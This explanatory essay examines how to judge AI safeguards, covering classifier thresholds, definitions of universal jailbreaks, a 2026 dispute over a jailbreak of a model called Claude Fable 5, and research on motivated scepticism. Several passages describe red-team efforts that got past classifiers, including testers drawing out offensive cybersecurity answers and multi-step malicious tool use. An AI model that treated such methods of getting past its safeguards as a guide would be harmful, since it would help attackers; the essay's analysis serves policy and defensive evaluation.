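# Absolute and Practical Standards for AI Safeguards: Why Debates Shift Them and How to Fix Them in Advance

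## What a safeguard does, and two bars it can be held to

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone cause it. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, add safeguards because many of the models' abilities can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that the hospital can repair it can also find that flaw for a thief. Safeguards sometimes fail. Developers, outside critics and governments disagree about how much failure is acceptable, and they often argue over a particular safeguard without first settling that question, or even raising it.

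Imagine a developer telling a critic that her company's chatbot now has a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents. The critic replies that somebody will find a wording the filter misses. She agrees, but says a second filter checks each answer before the user sees it. He expects that one to miss things too. She agrees again, but says the company reviews its records and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. He says they will open new ones. She explains that on the most dangerous subjects the company serves only laboratories it has vetted, and he asks what happens when somebody steals a laboratory's password.

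He raises reasonable objections and she answers them directly, but they could argue all afternoon because neither says how much failure is tolerable. Adding another filter would not settle the argument, since he can always suppose that it fails too. If he had said at the start that one success by one determined person was too many, she could have quickly conceded that her company would never meet that requirement, and they could have argued about whether it should offer the model at all. If they had agreed that a skilled attacker should need at least 200 hours of work to get usable instructions, they would have had a standard they could test the safeguards against.

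### The layers around a deployed model

The developer in the story left out the earliest safeguard, refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Alone, this does little against people who set out to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which the company ran 10,000 computer-written attempts against a version of Claude protected only by its training, and 86% succeeded.

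Her two filters are classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they rate as harmful. When Anthropic put classifiers on the same version of Claude, the success rate fell to 4.4%. A user whose request triggers a classifier may get a refusal or something milder. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice saying so.

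In monitoring, the company keeps records of requests and later searches them for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as an attack spread over many small questions. Anthropic announced with Fable 5 that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such patterns. Access control limits who can use a model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but at launch offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

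Other lists group safeguards differently. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the British government's AI testing body, groups refusal training and classifiers as "system safeguards". It lists "access safeguards" separately and adds "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. Maintenance matters because new ways around classifiers keep appearing, so a good test result becomes outdated. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, also includes measures taken before the model exists, such as removing certain material from the training data.

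Companies use these measures together so that a failure of one need not cause harm, a practice that engineers call defence in depth. Each of the critic's objections considered only one layer and was correct about it, but the critic did not estimate how often somebody would get through all the layers.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few behaviours, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so whoever has it can keep making such requests.

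*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. Each part of the definition reflects the threat the paper considers, an amateur who wants to make a weapon. The answers have to be reliable because amateurs cannot check them. The jailbreak has to work on most queries because making a weapon takes many steps, and help with one or two is not enough. The information has to be detailed and specific because general textbook knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

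The definition fits that threat well but others less well. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, a narrow jailbreak may be as bad as a universal one. Anthropic has since allowed for this in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak's rating can rise if it exposes a new and serious flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The definition also gives no number for "vast majority", and the choice of number can matter a great deal.

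### Why a classifier blocks harmless requests

A classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Typically, it scores each request for how harmful it seems, and the developer chooses a threshold above which it blocks the request. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

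Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests and misses 10% of the harmful ones, so about 5,000 harmless requests fail and 100 harmful ones succeed. At a stricter threshold, it blocks 5% of the harmless requests and misses 2% of the harmful ones, so about 50,000 harmless requests fail and 20 harmful ones succeed. The stricter threshold stops 80 more harmful requests but blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 560 for each additional harmful request stopped. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small increase in the false-positive rate blocks many more harmless requests. Whether the stricter threshold is worth using depends on what each harmful request would have led to.

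Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, and acknowledged that users would find this frustrating.

The margin is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Its classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic can better recognise those professionals. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, falls largely inside the margin. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but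 still blocks a large fraction. Ordinary debugging should pass, so blocking it is a false positive.

The wider a classifier's margin, the more harmless content it blocks, and the more ways there are to get past it without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls these cases minor jailbreaks. Reports of jailbreaks can therefore increase as a safeguard becomes stricter. But Anthropic also sets the margin, and an outsider may reasonably want to check whether the content inside it is as harmless as the company thinks.

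The prototype classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which users would not put up with for long. For the version meant for practical use, they first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one set of ordinary conversations, for example, the false-positive rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than without classifiers. Someone whose main worry is missed attacks would want to limit those first, then minimize false positives within that limit.

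Anthropic came close to that with biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, on the grounds that misuse there could be catastrophic. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it had rewritten the rules for what its classifier should catch, retrained it, and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content, but it gave a figure only for the drop in rerouted requests.

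A better classifier can block more harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, because it separates the two more cleanly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that does this in two stages. A first check that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate system, which decides whether to refuse. Since a flag at the first stage does not cause a refusal, that stage can flag more harmless conversations. Over a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, against 0.38% for its predecessor, and in testing it also let fewer attacks through. Making any given system stricter still means refusing more harmless queries.

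### The absolute bar and the practical bar

Judging whether a safeguard is good enough requires a bar as well as the 0.05% and 4.4% figures. The absolute bar requires that a safeguard never fail. The practical bar requires that any remaining failures do no more than a stated amount of harm, or add no more than a stated amount to existing risk.

If somebody finds a jailbreak, the safeguard has failed the absolute bar. Whether it has also failed a practical bar depends on how long the search took, what the jailbreak gave its finder that a library or another model would not have, and whether the company could have noticed in time.

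The result of a public contest in February 2025 depends on the bar used to judge it. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude protected by classifiers. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Under the contest's rules, one of them had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case, and the other two had used no technique that counted as universal. The safeguard therefore failed four times if the bar is that nobody gets all eight answers. If only universal jailbreaks count, it failed once, or twice with the borderline case. It may have passed a practical bar, such as 1,000 hours of collective effort before the first complete success.

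Anthropic's goal in an earlier, private test of the prototype was that no one would find a universal jailbreak. No one did, though participants extracted some harmful information. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper, was disappointed by that goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. He and the researchers agreed about what had happened but judged it by different bars.

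No current system would meet the absolute bar. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also reports that experts need increasing amounts of time to find one in certain models, which may matter a lot under a practical bar but doesn't help a system meet an absolute one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Even so, people in authority do invoke the absolute bar. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, a press report that Willison quoted said one way to resolve it was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, but conceded that this might be impossible.

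It is still reasonable to want an absolute bar if one failure could kill a very large number of people. But the only classifier certain to let nothing harmful through is one that blocks everything, so in practice the absolute bar is an argument for blocking a whole subject or not releasing the model. Those are respectable positions, and people who hold them would do better to defend them directly than to demand a perfect filter.

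A practical bar has the opposite weakness, since it can be so vague that a safeguard can hardly fail it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said its goal was to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" for the company to detect and prevent them before anyone used them at scale. This practical bar gives no number of hours, no cost and no definition of "at scale", so a company could claim to have met it after almost any result.

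### Acceptance criteria and moved standards

An acceptance criterion is a written statement, made before testing, of what result will count as good enough, so that people can check whether the bar has been met. Under the AI Security Institute's guide, the developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions, and only at the end decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Companies that sign the European Commission's code similarly define measurable levels of risk for each major danger, justify them, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. The code also calls for a "safety margin", meaning an allowance for mistakes in the company's own assessment, including the chance that people get round the safeguards.

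The developer still chooses the level, but it gives up the freedom to adjust its tolerance for risk when a release decision is near, as the Georgetown University think tank CSET (2025) explains. That freedom was wide, since CSET noted from assessments available in mid-2025 that acceptable risk thresholds at the leading AI companies appeared to be almost universally undefined. Outsiders also lacked a shared standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective".

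A moved standard is a requirement that someone raises or lowers after the evidence is in, without new information that warrants the change. In the 200-hour example, the critic moves the standard up if testers need 300 hours and he then says he meant 1,000. The company moves it down if testers need only 120 hours and it says, a week before launch, that 100 was always enough. But if a new tool lets amateurs do in a day what used to take an expert a month, and the critic asks for a higher figure in response, he has changed the requirement without moving it in this sense, because the tool is relevant new information.

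Critics and governments mostly have reason to push standards up, since they lose little when a model is delayed and would share in the blame or the damage if a safeguard failed. Developers have reason to let standards slip, which is harder for others to see. A critic has to state his new demands, but a company that never wrote its threshold down can lower it without telling anyone, possibly without noticing. The critic in the invented conversation has not moved a standard, because he never set one.

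## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models three days after their launch because of a reported jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, but officials called it serious. Fable 5 stayed off the market for almost three weeks while they argued, and neither side could cite a rule that both had accepted beforehand.

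### What Anthropic said at launch

In April, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks largely by itself. The company gave it only to selected organisations, at first 12 American technology and finance firms, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". In June it decided that its safeguards were strong enough. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), noted how quick this was, since less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards sufficient.

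Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, with Claude Opus 4.8 handling the requests that its classifiers flag. The classifiers matter because the model behind them is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, includes a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Mythos 5, which runs without Fable 5's safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

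Anthropic said at launch that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect. In the system card, it said it expected them to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", meaning people who attack a system to test it. This is more precise than the launch post's "slow and costly", but Anthropic never made it an acceptance criterion. It did not define what counted as holding up, or name a consequence if the classifiers lasted only two days. It promised a quick update to its defences, but only if a universal jailbreak became public.

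### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Outsiders began announcing jailbreaks almost at once. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said they showed useful answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and produce meaningful help.

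Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, made the finding that brought in the government. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Then on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

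The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post from the next day in which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied any such refusal. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, and outsiders probably cannot tell which is right.

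The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everybody.

### Anthropic's bar

That evening, Anthropic explained its aims in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It suspected that no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It had tried to keep any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. It said this made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models", and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According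 to Anthropic, the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. If a finding like that justified a recall, it said, the whole industry would more or less have to stop releasing models.

This is a practical bar, and it rests mostly on the comparison with other models. A jailbreak does not make someone more dangerous if it gives him only what he could get from an ordinary chatbot. On 30 June Anthropic published results to support the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that showed how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities.

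Those results come from Anthropic alone, and it had a lot to gain from them. They also cover only the flaws that Amazon's researchers used. An attacker who could have got the same answers elsewhere gained nothing from that demonstration, but might gain something if the method also worked on harder targets. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but the public has only the company's word for that too.

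The exploit code complicates Anthropic's account. On 12 June, the company described the demonstration as identifying a few minor flaws and did not mention the code. It disclosed the code on 30 June and called the whole episode routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only out of caution. However, Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request class exploit development as high-risk, so Amazon's finding could reasonably count as high-risk or low-risk. Anthropic published those categories only in July, so nobody outside the company could have checked the finding against them in June.

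### The officials' bar

The officials were worried about what else the model could do once somebody got past its safeguards, so their case did not depend on how much Amazon's researchers had got out of it. Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets somebody operate a cyberweapon must be serious. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as the same kind of threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's reply that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws therefore did not address the officials' concern.

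thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post that is scathing about the order, gives this argument its due with an image. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the trouble is that the bear got out, however little it ate. The blogger accepts this reasoning in many cases where something went wrong without doing harm, but thinks that in this case nothing went wrong.

The officials had good reasons to worry. The Firefox results show how much more dangerous the model is without its safeguards. The officials' report was only days old, and they could not know how widely the method worked. Anthropic had also spent years telling governments to take jailbreaks seriously. Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death", as The Decoder recalled in *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. According to several of Fox Business's sources, the administration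 had clearly told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. Even thezvi thinks that the White House must be able to have a model taken offline, that it deserves some deference when it claims an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

But if any bypass, however narrow, is serious enough to justify a withdrawal, the mistake was releasing the model, and the government, which knew the release date, should have objected before 9 June. One official complained to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, and Anthropic had said so in print on launch day. A source close to Anthropic says the government did not object, and the company says it had explicit approval.

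Herrera and Nolan, citing other press accounts, report that officials were also making a stricter demand, for guardrails that nobody could bypass. That would be an absolute standard, but there is little evidence that the government held to it. Axios presented it only as one option, and no named official is on record as demanding it. Sacks, the one adviser who argued the case under his own name, asked only that Anthropic patch this jailbreak, after which he thought the restriction should be lifted. This demand was practical, but it did not specify what to do about the next jailbreak.

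Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took the absolute version more seriously than the officials seem to have. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he agrees with the security experts that the demand cannot be met and concludes that society must either curtail language models until somebody invents a better technology or live with the consequences. Few people who want perfect safeguards accept that choice, though they should.

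Some of the government's reasons may have been unrelated to the jailbreak. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to the list of those approved to use Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to China, though an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak. A White House official said that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*. That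 is weak evidence, since the article is a digest of other outlets' reporting and the agency had already been asking for controls. If suspicion of China drove the order, no test of Fable's safeguards could have ended the dispute.

### The outside experts

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and once helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software, got a copy of Amazon's paper from Anthropic and believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the researchers used public code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers needed several manual steps to get output that, in her account, amounted to scripts for testing repairs. She denies that this was a bypass. She argues that defenders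 find, fix and test flaws this way every day, and that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic calls the code a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris sees it as a way to check that a repair works, and it can be both. Her reading deserves weight because she had the paper, and thezvi had seen nobody accuse her of misreading it. However, one of the parties gave her the paper, and she objects to the order partly because she opposes controlling this kind of ability in any model.

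Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, organised the open letter, which more than 100 security leaders signed. The number had reached nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. They mainly argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi as able to do what the jailbreak reports described. Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. They could speak with more authority about what other models do in their daily work than about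 what Amazon had found.

The test results in Anthropic's system card support half of the signers' claim. When models had to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. On a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones, against 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. Other models were nearly as good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, which was the ability the officials feared.

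A further test could have shown whether Amazon's method reached that far. thezvi proposed taking real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that the weaker models could not. One group would attack it through Fable with the reported method, and another would use the weaker models. If the first group did no better, the safeguards had withheld the capabilities they were meant to withhold. Anthropic's published comparison is easier to pass because it starts from flaws that the weaker models could also find.

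### Whether anybody had found a universal jailbreak

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic emphasized its claim that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Whether this was true depends on the definition. Anthropic had defined a universal jailbreak in a footnote to the launch post as one that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards, and in the system card as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sets a lower threshold. It defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few.

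The AI Security Institute got furthest against Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic published its findings in the system card. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity, such as how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools. They could not reliably get it to complete long malicious tasks, though they thought changes to the attack might make this possible. The Institute called the results interim and warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long the attack took.

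The jailbreak that took a few hours looks universal, or close to it, by CNAS's definition because it worked on a range of questions. It does not look universal by Anthropic's definition, because the long tasks still failed. Anthropic cares most about long tasks because it thinks they make widespread abuse possible. CNAS treats breadth and depth separately, while Anthropic uses "universal" to cover both. CNAS's account is not an independent check on the result, because it took the Institute's findings from the system card. It also left out that the longest tasks had not worked reliably.

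On launch day, Anthropic wrote that outside testing organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, and that the Institute had made progress towards one. Three days later, the company said only that no testers had found a universal jailbreak. That was still true by its own definition, but it left out the Institute's progress.

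Anthropic's other evidence is good but less direct than it sounds. The bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours was mostly a public contest against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Entrants had no programming access, which limited how much they could automate their attacks, and they could not go back a step after a block. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A smaller private contest against Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. A separate company, Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt one attack to the launch safeguards, again on Opus 4.8, then used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox. These results suggest that Fable's safeguards were hard to beat, especially on long tasks.

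The jailbreak's breadth mattered a great deal to Anthropic, which expects narrow jailbreaks and treats a universal one as the real danger. It mattered much less to Sacks, who considered any way around the safeguards serious. Other officials told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, which would make it universal by any definition. That claim doesn't fit either Moussouris's or Anthropic's account of the paper. In the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The term comes from a rating scheme that Anthropic drafted after the dispute, which considers other factors besides breadth.

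### The return on 1 July

Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more. Anthropic's post also says that the Commerce Department's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

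Officials may once have insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they accepted the patch that Sacks had asked for. In the post announcing the return, Anthropic said it still expected people to find more jailbreaks. It considered the disputed finding harmless, but ended the dispute with a fix that blocked more harmless requests. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hurt defenders, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

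By then, both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard and that the model had found flaws for them as a result. They still disagreed about how far the method reached, which a test like thezvi's could have answered, and about how far was too far, which they needed a standard to decide. Anthropic conceded on 30 June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and that developers had none for deciding which findings were most urgent. Senator Mark Warner, who wants tighter rules for AI, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards.

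Anthropic could have written down a standard on 9 June. For example, it might have said that it would withdraw Fable 5 if any method let a tester complete a stated number of attacks that Opus 4.8 cannot. Officials who thought the number too high could have said so before the launch. Amazon's researchers could have checked their finding against the standard before Jassy spoke to the Treasury Secretary.

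## Why people ask for more after an objection has been answered

Neither side could win the argument over Fable 5 because they had no agreed standard, but that doesn't explain why each side found the other's evidence so weak. Anthropic's test results did not persuade the officials, and Anthropic thought the finding that alarmed the officials was minor. Money and politics surely explain some of this. But psychologists have found that even people with almost nothing at stake check unwelcome evidence more carefully than welcome evidence, and sometimes change what they are asking for without noticing.

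Most participants in these experiments were American students, who judged medical tests, murder statistics, job applicants and coloured dots. The experiments did not study debates about AI safety, so applying the results to developers, critics and officials is an inference, and it is safer for some experiments than for others.

### Checking unwelcome evidence for longer

People can keep looking for reasons to reject a conclusion they dislike, but stop looking once they have enough support for one they like. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in three experiments in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work closely with the one they chose. They needed less information to decide that an unpleasant student was less intelligent than to decide that he was more intelligent. In a description of this work reprinted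 by Decision Science News, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert writes that people who liked a student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, while people who disliked him turned over a few and gave up.

The other two experiments used a fake medical test. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency, but the strip never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and told others it meant they had the deficiency. Those given the bad result took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more irregularities in their lives that might have affected the result, and they rated the test as less accurate.

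Everyone in these experiments was willing to look at evidence, but they stopped looking at different points. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. People stop sooner when they welcome a claim because almost any claim passes the first test, while hardly any passes the second.

Uneven checking can distort a body of evidence even if every check is fair. Suppose ten reports find that a safeguard held and ten find that it failed, and half of each group contain a flaw that takes an hour to spot. A critic who checks only the reassuring reports rejects five of them and keeps all ten alarming ones, so the evidence seems to run two to one against the safeguard. A developer who checks only the alarming reports ends up with the opposite ratio, even though both rejected only flawed reports.

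People treat arguments much as they treat test results. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments that contradict their beliefs and judge them weaker. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had participants read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the ones they disagreed with and accepted the others more or less uncritically, and the effects on their attitudes were strongest among those who knew most about politics. If this carries over to debates about AI safeguards, expertise will not protect professionals from this bias and may make it worse, because an expert can always think of another flaw to look for. But an expert's additional objections are also more likely to be good ones.

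The critic in the invented conversation about nerve agents behaves like a participant with the bad test result, since each answer leads him to look for another problem. Developers also look for problems in results they dislike. A company that receives a report of a jailbreak may ask whether anybody has reproduced it, whether the instructions would have worked and whether another model gives the same answer. These are good questions, but a clean test result deserves equally hard ones, such as whether the testers were skilled, had enough time and attacked the model that is actually on sale. Most of the hours in Anthropic's bug bounty went into attacks on an older model with similar safeguards, and a company pleased with the result has little reason to dwell on that.

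### Rating a study by its conclusion

People also judge the quality of a study partly by what it found. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) demonstrated this in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it doesn't.

Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe how Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read a card with one study's result and reported any change of opinion. The student then read a description of the study's method, some criticisms of it and replies from the study's researchers, rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, and again reported any change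 of opinion. The student then did the same with a second study. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. Lord and colleagues swapped which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain the ratings.

The table gives the average ratings of how well each study was conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8, for the original students and for 118 people whom Guess and Coppock tested online in 2014.

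| Study being rated | Supporters, Lord and colleagues | Opponents, Lord and colleagues | Supporters, Guess and Coppock | Opponents, Guess and Coppock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the death penalty deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Found that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each side thought the study that supported its view was better. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. The finding is solid, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect with essays on two controversial issues.

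Lord and colleagues also drew a stronger conclusion, which has held up less well. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further towards the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further away, so mixed evidence seemed to make the two sides disagree more. Guess and Coppock got the same pattern when they asked the same questions, but they noticed that the original study had no control group. Every student had read the same mixture of evidence, so the researchers could not see the effect of a different mixture. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against the death penalty, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

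The original study also relied on the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock note that no replication that measured opinions before and after has found this kind of polarisation. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that such polarisation occurs, but not often.

Two people who read the same test of a safeguard will probably disagree about how good the test was, but both will probably move somewhat towards its result. That is a reason to keep publishing tests, even for people who have made up their minds.

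In the original data, when opponents of the death penalty had seen only the result of the study that found deterrence, they moved slightly towards it, by 0.4 points. After they had read about the method and its critics, they reported having moved 0.9 points the other way. The details gave them something to object to, and tests of AI safeguards come with many details and real weaknesses, so a reader who wants to discount one can usually find a reason. Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct a reasonable-looking justification. If she is right, a vague test leaves more room for bias than a precise one.

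### When it is reasonable to doubt contrary evidence

The main objection to this research is that people with strong prior beliefs ought to be more sceptical of results that contradict them. If a bathroom scale shows that a man has lost 20 kilos overnight, he should suspect the scale. Even the participants in the medical experiments had a decent reason to doubt their results, since it is sensible for a healthy student to test again after a surprising diagnosis from a paper strip.

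Tappin, Pennycook and Rand apply this objection to the standard experiments on political bias in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. When researchers show participants the same study with its result reversed, they change both whether the result suits the participants' politics and whether it fits what the participants already believed about the facts. Either change could explain why participants rate the study differently, so the difference doesn't prove that anybody was motivated to reach a conclusion.

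Two unbiased readers can disagree sharply about the quality of the same report without either making a mistake. Suppose a report finds that a safeguard meets its bar. Before reading it, both readers think there is a 70% chance that the testers did their work properly, in which case the report is right, and a 30% chance that they botched it, in which case the report is no better than a coin toss. But one reader thinks it 90% likely that the safeguard meets the bar, and the other thinks it 10% likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the first reader should then be about 81% sure that the testers did their work properly, and the second only about 32% sure.

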